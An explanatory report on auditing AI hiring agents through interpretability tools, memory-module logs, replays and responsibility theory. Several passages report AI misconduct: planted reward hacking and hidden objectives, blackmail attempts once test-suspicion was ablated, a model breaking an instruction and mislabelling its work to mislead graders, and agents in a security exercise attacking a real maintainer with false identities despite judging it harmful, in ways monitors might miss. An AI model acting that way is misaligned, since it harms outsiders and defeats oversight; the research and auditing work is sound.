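All these readings can show that something inside the network tracks a decision, but not that it affects the decision. Anthropic illustrates this with a scoreboard, which tracks a game perfectly even though changing its numbers doesn't change how anyone plays. Likewise, a feature for "prestigious school" might be active whenever the hiring agent approves someone, only because applicants from those schools often have strong CVs. If an investigator suppresses the feature and the agent's decisions change, then the feature was helping to cause them.

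Karvonen and Marks carried out an intervention of this kind. From a separate set of invented scenarios, they found the direction in the activations that distinguished Black from white people, and another that distinguished men from women. They then moved every activation to the midpoint along each direction:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot u - m)\,u$$

Here $u$ is the unit vector along the direction, and $m$ is the midpoint between the two groups. The edit removes the difference between the groups along that direction and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points fell to below 2.5 points, and usually below 1.

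The same edit also removed most of the preference for applicants linked to historically Black colleges. An input test alone could not have shown how the college names produced that preference. The researchers had not used colleges to find the directions, so the edit's effect is good evidence that the names worked largely through the model's representation of race rather than, say, location or academic standing.

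Interventions can also mislead, because a large edit, such as heavy ablation of the J-space, may damage the network in general. Karvonen and Marks first tried setting the directions to zero, which left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. Even the gentler edit lowered one model's score on a broad knowledge test by 3.7 percentage points. A useful control is to make an equally large change in a random direction, as Ferrara did in his experiments on injected pain.

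Interventions can also reveal why a model behaves well. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a staged scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude never attempted blackmail in 180 trials. But the J-lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the scenario, and Claude wrote that it was being tested in 71% of trials. When the researchers removed the J-lens directions for such words, that figure fell to 3%, and Claude attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 trials. It still refused to blackmail the executive in the great majority of trials, usually on ethical grounds, so its suspicion was only one reason it held back.

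### Two audits with the J-lens

Gurnee and colleagues also used the J-lens to look for misconduct that other researchers had trained into two models. The first had learned to cheat on programming tasks. The researchers compared four stages of its training:

1. a baseline version, before any training related to cheating;
2. a version that had also trained on invented documents describing ways to cheat;
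3. a version that had then practised on real programming tasks, where it learned to cheat often;
4. a version that had finally received safety training, which made it behave well in ordinary conversation but not on longer programming tasks.

They gave each version 40 ordinary coding requests, such as writing a function to check credit card numbers, and counted how often words like "fake", "trick" and "secretly" appeared in the top ten of the readout at the start of the answer. When the answer opened with "I", the baseline showed almost none of these words. The other three showed many, even on requests with no opportunity to cheat. The count rose with practice and fell only partly after safety training.

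The words were already common in the second version, before it had practised cheating, so they might partly reflect what the model had read about cheating rather than an intention to cheat. The J-lens also showed no sign of a problem in any version on requests unrelated to coding, so an auditor who tried only those requests would have missed the problem.

The second model had the hidden objective of pleasing reward models. Gurnee and colleagues checked whether "reward" or "bias" appeared among the top 25 words at the start of its answer. The words appeared consistently, whether the prompt asked for a banana bread recipe, the product of 17 and 23, or a description of the model itself, but never in a baseline model without the objective. The older logit lens showed neither word in the misaligned model.

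Both results show that training can leave a readable trace of a disposition that the model's answers don't reveal. But the researchers knew each secret beforehand, so they could choose which words to count. Someone without that knowledge might have overlooked "reward" and "bias" in a list of mostly words like "assistant" and "chat".

### How often do auditors find a planted problem?

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested auditing tools by giving them to an investigator that did not know what to look for. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to confess. The investigator, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most runs it had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour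 and succeeded if any of them was right.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper that has the model continue raw text | 58.0% |
| A helper that has the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A helper that writes the opening of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools work without looking inside the network. An investigator used one of them to discover that a model gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. When asked to write a user's message, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator followed up on that clue.

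Internal tools helped on some models. On one that was sceptical of AI regulation, a sparse autoencoder raised the success rate from 1 run in 16 to 8, and an activation oracle reached 14. But on average, internal tools helped only with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder of two kinds of training against confession. No tool beat plain chat by more than about two percentage points on models that had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training. The hiring agent's preference also came from examples, although nobody trained the agent to hide it.

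Investigators sometimes had good evidence and failed to use it. In one case, the model had cheated on programming tests and the autoencoder showed features related to competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles. Steering models towards honesty made them report faults they didn't have, which misled investigators.

Natural language autoencoders did better in a narrower test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an agent investigate a model whose aim was to please reward models. With the autoencoder, the agent could identify that aim without seeing any of the model's training data. It could not do so reliably with sparse autoencoders. The result depended on which layer the researchers examined. At a later layer, the autoencoder's descriptions included particular quirks but not the aim behind them.

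### Problems that nobody planted

Planted problems may be unusually easy to find. In the experiment on thousands of natural behaviours, Karvonen and colleagues gave a strong model, Claude Opus 4.8, a transcript and asked whether an edit to the prompt would change the outcome. Sometimes the model could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of these tools improved its predictions, even after Claude Fable 5 spent a night adjusting how Opus used them.

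The researchers suggest that this is because narrow training often makes a model represent something absent from the prompt, like "reward" when the request is for banana bread, and this stands out. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt. The tools' descriptions nearly always included both the feature that mattered and the behaviour it produced, but not the connection between them. For edits that did change the outcome, the natural language autoencoder's descriptions included a statement that one thing caused the other in only 0.6% of cases.

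The hiring agent's preference will probably present the same difficulty. The school's name is in the CV, so it would be expected to appear in a readout. The investigator needs to know whether the name affected the verdict, and can't learn that from a list of active concepts.

The experiment tested the tools only where a simple edit to the prompt could give the answer, and it didn't allow the predictor to intervene on the network. Internal tools may be more useful when no such edit exists, for example when an auditor wants to know whether a model suspects it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues defend the tools as a source of ideas that other methods can check. Karvonen and colleagues reply that in each of that paper's debugging examples, Claude Opus could have guessed the cause from a description of the behaviour.

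### What internal inspection can miss

The J-lens misses concepts that have no single-token name, and it does not show how concepts relate to each other. A readout containing "school", "strong" and "reject" would not show whether the agent had counted the school for or against the applicant. Gurnee and colleagues report that they could make no sense of the top words at some positions, and they don't know whether those words are noise or content they failed to recognise. If training has turned the preference into an automatic response, the preference may leave no trace in the J-space, so a readout that shows no sign of it is not evidence that the agent is fair.

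The more expressive methods require a lot of computation, which limits their use. A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, so covering a transcript of more than about ten thousand tokens is impractical. Training one for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. The J-lens needs only one matrix multiplication per layer once someone has computed the matrices, so investigators could use it to screen many more decisions.

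Inspecting models' internals may become more important as models write down less of their reasoning. Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, though OpenAI says it did not intend this. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects models' thoughts to become harder to monitor. Researchers have already used internal tools to find unspoken reasoning in Claude Mythos Preview. The model used a macro, a kind of programming shortcut, after being told not to, and set a label in its program to indicate that it had used none. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found descriptions of its activations in which the label was a way to mislead whoever graded the work.

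To use any of these internal methods, an investigator needs the network's activations and usually its weights. A developer has access to both, as does anyone who downloads an open model. An employer who leases a closed model can normally only send it text and read the replies. That employer could discover the preference for certain schools by swapping school names, but could not trace how the network produces it. Even complete access to the network would not reveal that the nightly program had changed the wording of the note about small firms, because the change happened before the network processed the note.

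## How can the modules that run around a model be inspected?

The nightly program in the hiring case reads and writes text. If someone has kept the note from before and after each rewrite, an ordinary file comparison will show what changed, without anyone having to interpret activations. Most modules around current models can be checked the same way, because they are either ordinary software or second models that pass text to the first. But people often keep only the latest version, or don't know that there was an earlier one.

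### What runs, and when

Some modules work between conversations. Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Sleep-time Compute*, proposed a use for a model's idle time. Normally a model receives background material $c$ and a question $q$ together. In their method, a model first rewrites the material, adding inferences that it expects to be useful, before anyone has asked anything:

$$S(c) \to c', \qquad T_b(q, c') \to a$$

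The rewriting step $S$ turns the original material $c$ into $c'$, and the answering step $T_b$ uses $c'$ to produce the answer $a$ with a computing budget $b$. On two sets of maths problems, the models needed only about a fifth as much computation when answering to reach the same accuracy. But the answering model receives $c'$ instead of $c$, so it can't check a doubtful inference against the original.

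Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a related service, a job that reads an agent's memory notes and up to 100 transcripts of past sessions, then writes a new set of notes that merges duplicates, replaces outdated entries and adds new "insights". The job takes minutes to hours, leaves the old notes unchanged and keeps a transcript of its own work. Customers can review the changes before they take effect or let the service update memory automatically, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026). Anthropic's *Using agent memory* explains that an automatic message at the start of a session gives the agent the location of its notes and the customer's description of them. The agent will know that the job rewrote its notes only if the customer says so or the notes record it.

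When an agent's history grows too long in the middle of a task, a program compresses it by replacing the older part with a summary, and later summaries are summaries of that summary.

Routers and filters act on single messages. In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a router that moves sensitive conversations to a different model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the router switches models message by message and that ChatGPT will name the active model if asked (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Decoder pointed out that users get no other notice. Because the router chooses again for each message, a user who asks which model wrote a reply may get the answer from a different model.

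On Claude Fable 5 and its successors, smaller AI systems called classifiers check every request. Many blocked requests go to a less capable model, and Anthropic intends the user to see this happen. The classifiers make mistakes. *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, an article from Understanding AI, reports that "What is protein?" once triggered the switch, though the same question later got a normal answer. A similar mistake in the hiring case could send a biologist's application to a weaker model than the one used for the other applicants.

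Fortune (2026) reported in June that Fable 5 would still answer some restricted requests, but with interventions that made the answers less useful, and that users would not be told. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. An employer who leased the model could have logged every request and reply without discovering the interventions.

### Why simple software goes unnoticed

Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, read the code of twelve open-source projects for personal agents. The assistant OpenClaw has an optional job that moves recent material into long-term memory without notifying the user. Another assistant, Sentient, merges records and resolves contradictions when idle, and its replies may then change without explanation. GAIA's instructions allow only the user's own statements as evidence about the user, while the companion app Miru also stores the model's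 impressions. A user can't tell from a familiar-sounding reply which kind of memory it draws on. Feng and colleagues didn't run the programs, so their findings cover what the code is built to do but not how often it does it.

Notes also lose their source. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the term *memory bias* for an inference, such as "likely low income", that an agent makes once and carries into every later interaction, although no original record contained it. The missing source can also change the model's behaviour. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) cites an experiment in which Chen and colleagues varied only the apparent source of identical wrong claims in maths and logic problems. Models openly corrected a claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it appeared to come from a user,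 a tool or a memory than when it appeared as their own thought.

The effects can also appear long after the change. *Procedure Inference as Memory* (2026) tests hiring assistants that work out, over two weeks and several vacancies, which of a recruiter's requirements are strict and which are flexible. A mistaken inference from one vacancy could therefore affect applicants for another. In *Memory Contagion* (2026), a biased evaluator scores one agent's work, and a second agent then draws on that stored work. Bias could pass to the second agent even though it had never dealt with the evaluator, but how far depended on the kind of bias. By the time someone complains, the evidence may be gone. i-SCOOP reports that Anthropic keeps superseded versions of a memory for 30 days, and only the recent ones for longer.

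These methods only work if a module leaves text behind. *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (Lee, McLeish and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that periodically converts recent text into changes to numbers stored inside the network and then clears its record of that text. An investigator then has no two versions of a note to compare and has to fall back on methods for reading activations.

### A record of one decision

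The employer in the hiring case could keep a record like this one for each application. The entries are invented.

| Field | Entry for the rejected applicant |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, and the settings that control randomness |
| Instructions | Full text, from both developer and employer |
| Application | The CV as the model received it |
| Memory note | "Small firms prepare people badly." Written by the nightly program on 9 March, from a manager's note of 9 February: "Two recruits from small firms needed extra training" |
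| Compression | None during this task |
| Router and filters | No change of model, no text removed |
| Output | "Reject", with the explanation about budgets |
| Replay | Results of running the application again with the manager's original note |

The memory entry shows the distortion before any replay. Some of the other entries are already available on commercial platforms. Anthropic's memory log identifies the agent and session behind each memory, according to *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*. Anthropic also tells developers that its programming interface reports which classifier blocked a request. But a log of who last wrote a note would identify only the nightly program. Tracing the program's sentence back to the manager's requires a stored link between them.

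### Switching one module off

A record shows what the agent had in front of it, which is not the same as what made the difference. Reading the transcript is a poor way to find out. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, cites a 2025 benchmark called Who&When, on which the best language-model judges identified the step that caused a failure only about 14% of the time. The alternative is to run the task again with one thing changed. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) gives the basic formula:

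$$\Delta U(e_i) = U(\tau) - U(\tau[e_i \to \varnothing])$$

Here $\tau$ is the whole run, $e_i$ is one event in it, and $U$ is a score for the outcome. The second term is the score after someone removes the event and lets the agent carry on from there.

Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) inspected compression in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, using an agent that worked in simulated apps. At 590 points where the program had compressed the agent's history, they returned the apps to the same state and let the agent continue for up to five actions, sometimes with the full recent history and sometimes with the new summary. Over 4,640 runs, compression caused about 11 extra blocked or failed actions per 100 at the first step. Information loss can't be the whole explanation, since the agent could look up the same facts again in the apps. *Adapting Context Compression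 for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) adds that a small number of compressions cause the severe damage, so a good average is weak evidence about any one compression.

In the hiring case, suppose an investigator runs the rejected application 100 times under each of four conditions, with either version of the note and with either the applicant's own school or a favoured one. The investigator counts the rejections:

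| Rejections per 100 runs | Applicant's own school | Favoured school |
|---|---|---|
| **Rewritten note** | 96 | 88 |
| **Original note** | 90 | 12 |

Restoring only the original note lowers rejections from 96 to 90. With 100 runs in each condition, that difference could be chance, and the investigator might conclude that the nightly program wasn't responsible. Changing only the school has just a slightly larger effect. Changing both lowers rejections to 12. Either influence alone was enough to get the application rejected in most runs, so removing only one made little difference.

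Shah handles such cases with the *Shapley value*, which averages a factor's effect over every combination of the others. The note's effect is 6 points with the applicant's own school and 76 with a favoured one, which averages to 41. The school's effect is 8 or 78 points, depending on the note, which averages to 43. Together they account for the full drop of 84. In a test on an artificial failure that occurred only when two steps both went wrong, Shah's method gave those steps 0.44 and 0.45 and an irrelevant third step about zero, close to the right answer. The number of combinations doubles with each extra module, so with many modules an investigator can only sample them. Shapley values also only divide up an effect, so the employer would still need the table to see that fixing the note alone would have left this applicant with a 90% chance of rejection.

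### When a replay misleads

A replay can differ from the original run if the saved state it starts from is incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 mid-task states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, restored them, and compared what followed with the original run. A fixed program chose the actions, so no language model added randomness. The replay departed from the original in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. Five copies restored from the same snapshot always agreed with each other, so comparing only the copies would not have revealed the problem. The snapshots had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers, and restoring it removed every difference.

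The final task grades never changed, and nobody knows how much such differences matter when a model makes the choices. Still, it takes little work to replay a decision unchanged before altering anything. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that Min and colleagues didn't measure whether their restored states matched the originals, though they rebuilt both sides of each comparison in the same way.

Investigators often cannot replay a leased model's run exactly. Shah explains that hosted models can give different answers to the same input even with randomness set to zero, because rounding errors depend on how the provider groups requests. Investigators can then only compare how often different answers occur over many runs, and only while the provider still offers that version of the model.

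Restoring one note also does not show what would have happened if the nightly program had never run. The rewritten note may have influenced dozens of earlier verdicts, and those verdicts may have produced notes of their own. To learn the program's full effect, the employer would have to replay every decision since February.

### Privacy, storage and secrecy

The most serious drawback for applicants is the loss of privacy. A full record holds their CVs, the agent's remarks about them and, in this case, a manager's complaint about two recruits. Dreaming needs stored transcripts, so Anthropic doesn't offer it under its zero-retention terms, except on systems that customers host themselves. i-SCOOP reports that old versions of a memory survive when someone deletes it, although a separate command can scrub them. An employer can reduce the exposure by storing a note's date, author and original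 wording without the recruits' names, and by deleting the record after the period for complaints ends, as far as record-keeping law allows.

Storage costs little compared with replays. Under Anthropic's limits of 2,000 memories of 100 kilobytes each, a full memory store holds about 200 megabytes of text, while the table above took 400 runs for one applicant. It therefore makes sense to record every decision but replay only contested ones and a random sample.

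Developers have reason to keep instructions and filter rules secret, because people who know what triggers a filter can word their requests to avoid it. This doesn't justify hiding the fact that a filter acted. The applicant's record could state that a filter removed a paragraph, while an independent auditor holds the rule.

### Should the model know about its own modules?

If the hiring agent could see that a program had written the note on 9 March from a remark about two people, it could tell the applicant when asked, and it might give the note less weight. The rewriting would then no longer be a background process. *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory* (2026) describes a version of this in which a second model checks each retrieved memory for bias and attaches a warning, so that the main agent can treat the memory with suspicion.

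A warning may not be enough, because models are bad at ignoring information in their context. In *Beyond Similarity* (2026), agents with access to true but often irrelevant memories of a user failed tests of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) about 37.5% to 44.9% of the time, compared with 19.3% without memory. Feng and colleagues make the related point that a limit on an agent's actions depends on the model's compliance if it is written into a prompt, but not if it is written into code. A general warning that "a program may have edited your notes" could even do harm by giving the agent an excuse for any bad decision.

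Specific information avoids most of these problems. Each note can include its source and date, and each reply can include the name of the model that wrote it. Withholding information from a model is easier to justify when the information is exactly how a filter meant to catch the model's own misconduct works, since the model might learn to evade the filter.

### Agents that give and demand accounts

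*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) proposes that agents take part in accountability, both by explaining their conduct and by asking other agents to explain theirs. It adopts a sequence from research on public administration in which one party gives an account, the other questions it, and the questioner then reaches a judgement and may order a remedy. Before this can happen, an agent has to keep a trace of each task, including the circumstances, the options it considered and the results.

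In one invented example, a robot in an earthquake relief operation delivers supplies hours late. A human operator questions it and learns that it didn't request a new aerial survey because its rules allowed one only if its map was at least a day old. Nobody had noticed that this was a bad rule. The operator shortens the limit to one hour and postpones the drones' maintenance so they can fly more often. A few days later several drones break down, and it takes a second inquiry to trace the breakdowns to the postponed maintenance.

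In the hiring case, a checking agent could ask for an explanation whenever a rejected applicant complains. It would ask the hiring agent which notes it had used, get their original wording from the memory program, and then ask the hiring agent what it would have decided with that wording. Cranefield and Oren want agents to handle such "what-if" questions in dialogue. A language model's answer might be a confabulation, so the checking agent should test the hiring agent's prediction by running the application again with the original notes.

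Cranefield and Oren leave open how an agent should decide which details to keep, and how to stop each inquiry from adding another layer of procedure. They point out that an inquiry takes time and should be worth that time. A checking agent could make many inquiries quick enough to be routine, provided the employer has given it the old notes and permission to rerun decisions.

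## Which people should answer for what the agent does?

An employer that replays a decision may learn exactly what caused it and still not know who should answer for it. In the hiring case, the developer never meant to teach the agent to prefer certain schools, and the employer never asked for the preference. The recruiter who relayed the rejection had read a sensible explanation about budgets. Philosophers speak of a *responsibility gap* when a machine causes harm and no person seems to have had enough knowledge or control to be blamed.

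### The argument for a gap

Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004. His argument has two main premises:

1. *Control.* People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and influence its behaviour.
2. *Learning.* A machine that learns changes the rules it works by, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict or influence its behaviour well enough.

If the machine also cannot be responsible, nobody is responsible. Matthias thought that people would have to either give up such machines or accept harms that the usual ideas of responsibility cannot handle.

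In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow reached a similar conclusion by ruling out each candidate for blame. He imagined a weapon that chooses its own targets and bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned the army that this could happen, and blaming them for the machine's choices would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commander accepted a risk when he launched the weapon, but the more the weapon really chooses for itself, the less fair it is to blame him for its choice. Punishing the weapon makes no sense, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow thinks a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, so he concludes that using such weapons would be wrong.

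The control premise is too strong if it requires people to foresee the particular act. The owner of a dog that has bitten two visitors can be to blame for a third bite without knowing whom the dog would bite or when. If the premise requires people to foresee only the kind of harm, it is plausible, but then the learning premise often fails, because developers know that training can leave an agent with preferences nobody intended, even if they can't say which ones. The argument works best for harms of a kind that nobody had reason to expect, so the responsibility gap is narrower than Matthias and Sparrow thought.

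### An agent that cannot warn anyone

Matthias was writing about machines that keep learning while people use them. In *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem*, Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone (2026) point out that a deployed agent's weights are fixed while it works. This helps the people in charge because they can test for a preference that stays the same. The nightly program in the hiring case removes some of that advantage because it keeps changing the notes the agent works from, so the results of a test in March may not hold in June.

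An agent also can't warn its supervisors about an influence it cannot report, although only the agent is present at every decision. A trainee recruiter who doubts her own judgement can tell her manager, and a colleague who notices that he keeps choosing people from his old university can ask someone else to take over. The hiring agent can't do either about its preference for certain schools.

The agent's own explanation may also give people a reason to stop investigating, because a confabulation can sound as specific as a true explanation. A record of good behavior can mislead them too. Lasser-Chere and colleagues warn against treating it as a sign of good character, since behavior under familiar conditions is weak evidence of how the agent will behave under new ones.

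These problems mostly affect people who depend on the agent's explanations, such as the recruiter and her manager. They affect the developer much less, because it can test the agent without asking for its reasons. An organisation that knows how often such explanations miss the real cause can hardly excuse itself by saying it believed one.

### Four gaps instead of one

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that the phrase "responsibility gap" covers four problems:

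- a *culpability gap*, in which nobody can fairly be blamed;
- a *moral accountability gap*, in which people can't explain to each other what they did with the machine's help, which is close to a failure of answerability;
- a *public accountability gap*, in which officials can't explain decisions to citizens;
- an *active responsibility gap*, in which the people who should prevent harm don't know that this is their job, or lack the means or motivation to do it.

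Each gap can exist without the others. If the employer has kept good records, it can explain to the applicant that an altered note and a preference for certain schools led to the rejection, even if nobody deserves blame for it. The active responsibility gap matters most before a decision is made. An employer can close much of it by naming the person who must test the agent and giving her time to do it.

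Santoni de Sio and Mecacci want designers to keep the whole system, including the organisation around the machine, responsive to human reasons. They also want at least one person involved to understand both the machine and her own responsibility for it. Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, objects that keeping control over a machine's operations risks losing the benefits of automating them. That loss would be serious if a recruiter had to repeat every assessment. But people can also keep control by testing a sample of decisions and being able to stop the agent, which loses much less of the benefit.

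### Taking on responsibility in advance

A person might also close the responsibility gap by agreeing to be held responsible. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens have proposed that a sufficiently senior officer could accept responsibility beforehand for whatever an autonomous weapon does, even if nothing else connects her to a particular death. People often make smaller promises of this kind, as when a host says she will pay for anything her guests break.

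A promise can fill the gaps in answerability and repair, but not the gap in culpability. The host has to pay if a guest drops a glass because she promised to, but her promise doesn't make her careless. In the same way, an executive who signs for the hiring agent can owe applicants an explanation and a remedy, but her signature can't make her blameworthy for an influence that nobody could have found.

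Whoever makes the promise must also do so freely and have the power to keep it. An executive who can suspend the agent and pay compensation meets both conditions, but a junior recruiter whose contract makes her "responsible for all AI-assisted decisions" meets neither.

### Whoever presses the button

Calderonio holds humans responsible for an autonomous process because someone has to start it. He imagines a factory where robots build cars and the only human task is to press a start button at the beginning of each cycle. One day a part is missing, so the robots make a substitute from other parts, and the finished car differs from the design. The person who pressed the button couldn't have foreseen this, and Calderonio grants that holding her responsible for all of it may be too much. But he denies that the robots decided anything. They ran a program that already allowed them to adapt, and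 nothing would have happened if she hadn't pressed the button.

Calderonio then tries harder versions of the case. A factory that could build any object would still need someone to specify which one. A line of code that made the robots refuse at random would only carry out another choice by the programmer. People respond to outside triggers too, but someone woken by an alarm clock can stay in bed. He also thinks that Sparrow's comparison with parents fails for the people who use a machine, because a grown-up child acts without its parents, while the machine still needs a person to start it. The commander can therefore still be blamed, because he could have left the weapon switched off and could foresee that a weapon choosing its own targets might choose wrongly.

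This is a good argument that there is always somebody to ask why the process was running. Calderonio says that it may narrow the gap without entirely closing it, since knowing that some error is possible is different from being able to foresee the particular error that occurred. The argument doesn't depend on his further claim that the machine is not an agent, since a teacher who sends a pupil on an errand can be asked why she did so, even though the pupil is an agent.

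Several people, however, could be said to have started the hiring agent. Engineers began its training, a manager signed the lease, a technician scheduled the program that runs each night while everyone is asleep, and a recruiter uploads applications each morning. Calderonio says that the act of starting the machine contains the last relevant human will behind the harm. Here, that would be the will of the recruiter, who has less control over the agent than any of the others.

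Even people who build the trigger that starts an agent don't always think it settles who is responsible for what the agent does. Feng and colleagues interviewed ten people who had built or modified their own AI companions. They understood the timers that woke their companions, but sometimes still regarded what a companion did next as its own choice. For Feng and colleagues, accountability depends partly on whether users can inspect, revise and enforce the settings. By that test, the recruiter has little to answer for, because she can't see the training data or change the schedule.

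### Blame that falls on the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* to describe how a person like the recruiter can end up being blamed. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. Similarly, the person closest to an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the system's reputation, even though she had little control over what it did.

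One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected, so the pilots had to take control at a very difficult moment. They reacted wrongly, but years of automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at that altitude. John Danaher has suggested a reason to expect unfair blame in such cases. People who have suffered harm often want someone to punish, and if there is no suitable person they may settle for an unsuitable one.

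Adding a human reviewer can make this worse. In *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, a paper on medical diagnosis in sub-Saharan Africa, Brown and Yamoah (2026) say that accountability stays with a clinician who reviews and endorses a system's output, and becomes unclear when nobody does. That is reasonable if the reviewer is able to disagree. But a recruiter who approves 200 verdicts a day and sees only the agent's explanations has neither the time nor the information to do so. Her approval checks almost nothing, but it lets the employer say that a person made every decision.

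### Knowledge, power and benefit

A better rule than "whoever acted last" asks three questions about each person or organisation:

1. *Knowledge.* Could they have found out about the influence with reasonable effort?
2. *Power.* Could they have changed the process, stopped it, or kept its effects from reaching anyone?
3. *Benefit.* Did they choose to have the process running, and do they gain from it?

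People are to blame only if they knew about the background process and had power over it. Whoever can find out what happened has a duty to explain it. The duty to repair any harm falls first on those who are to blame or, if nobody is, on those who benefit.

The rule gives sensible answers in some easy cases. A cleaner who could unplug the employer's server isn't to blame, because she has no reason to unplug it. An academic who knows that hiring agents often have hidden preferences isn't to blame either, because he has no say over this one. Graduates of the favoured schools gain from the preference, but they owe the rejected applicant nothing because they didn't choose to run the agent.

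Companies can't escape such a rule by staying ignorant, because they have a duty to find out and the first question is what they could have found out. If a developer forbids its customers to test the agent, the employer has less chance to know, and the developer should answer for the result because it took that chance away.

Blame also doesn't have to add up to a fixed total. If both companies could easily have swapped the school names and neither did, each is fully to blame, and neither can reduce its fault by pointing to the other. The companies do need some way to divide the cost of putting things right, since their shares must add up to the whole. The vaguest part of the rule is "reasonable effort", because a company that didn't run the test will probably say it would have been too expensive.

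To apply the rule to the hiring case, suppose the developer supplies the nightly program and the employer lets it update the notes without review. The supervisor is the manager who watches the agent's overall results. The user is the recruiter who submits applications and relays the verdicts.

| Background process | Developer | Deployer | Supervisor | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation inside the network: a CV's layout pushes the verdict towards "reject" | Most: can test, inspect and retrain | Some: can test layouts or use one standard form | Little: can pass on odd verdicts | Very little |
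| Module around the model: the program alters the note | Some: should keep old versions and sources | Most: chose updates without review and can restore the note | Some, if she can read the notes | Little: can query a sweeping note if she sees it |
| Disposition from training: the preference for certain schools | Most for leaving it in the agent | Much for its effects: can swap or hide school names | Some: can notice a pattern across applicants | Little: sees one case at a time |

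The entries can change once an applicant complains, because the supervisor then has a reason to look at the pattern and is at fault if she ignores it. If she reports it and her director does nothing, the director becomes more to blame. The companies benefit in every row, since the developer collects a fee and the employer saves work, while the two employees would be paid anyway. The companies should therefore bear the cost of repair.

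### A test that reached a real software project

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a security exercise in which agents had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 10 of 122 runs, agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

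Several factors contributed to the incident. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters, as was common in such tests. Mistakes in some of the instructions made the task seem impossible by permitted means. Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet against outsiders, and the runs had no purpose-built monitoring. The institute says it had judged internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough. Anthropic, which had trained the model, counted unsanctioned actions in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs (*An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026).

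Outside experts disagreed about how much to blame the institute. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, as saying, "You just don't test without monitoring." Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice", though he agreed that purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start.

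In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at the institute (2026) later compared what the model did with how it judged those actions. They recreated the situation in a simulation with no internet access. They edited the summary of earlier work from which the model continued its task, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With more evidence, Mythos 5 more often answered, when asked separately, that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it went on attacking just as often. It still attacked in 3 of 25 runs after the researchers added an explicit instruction not to. Five other models also often went ahead in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would cause harm.

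This does not show that a process the model could not access caused its conduct. When asked, the model could state that the attack was harmful, so it had access to that judgement at least then. It may not have considered the question while working. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained any written reasoning about real-world harm. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect a form of "motivated reasoning", in which the model favoured conclusions that let it finish the task. For example, it took a file of instructions for AI coding tools as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human developers use such files too. The researchers also suggest that its training may carry over less well to long tasks than to direct questions. They describe their evidence about causes as indirect, and much of it consists of the models' own words.

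Faulty reasoning can mislead supervisors, whatever its cause. Järviniemi and colleagues report that in a similar incident at Anthropic, the company's monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified.

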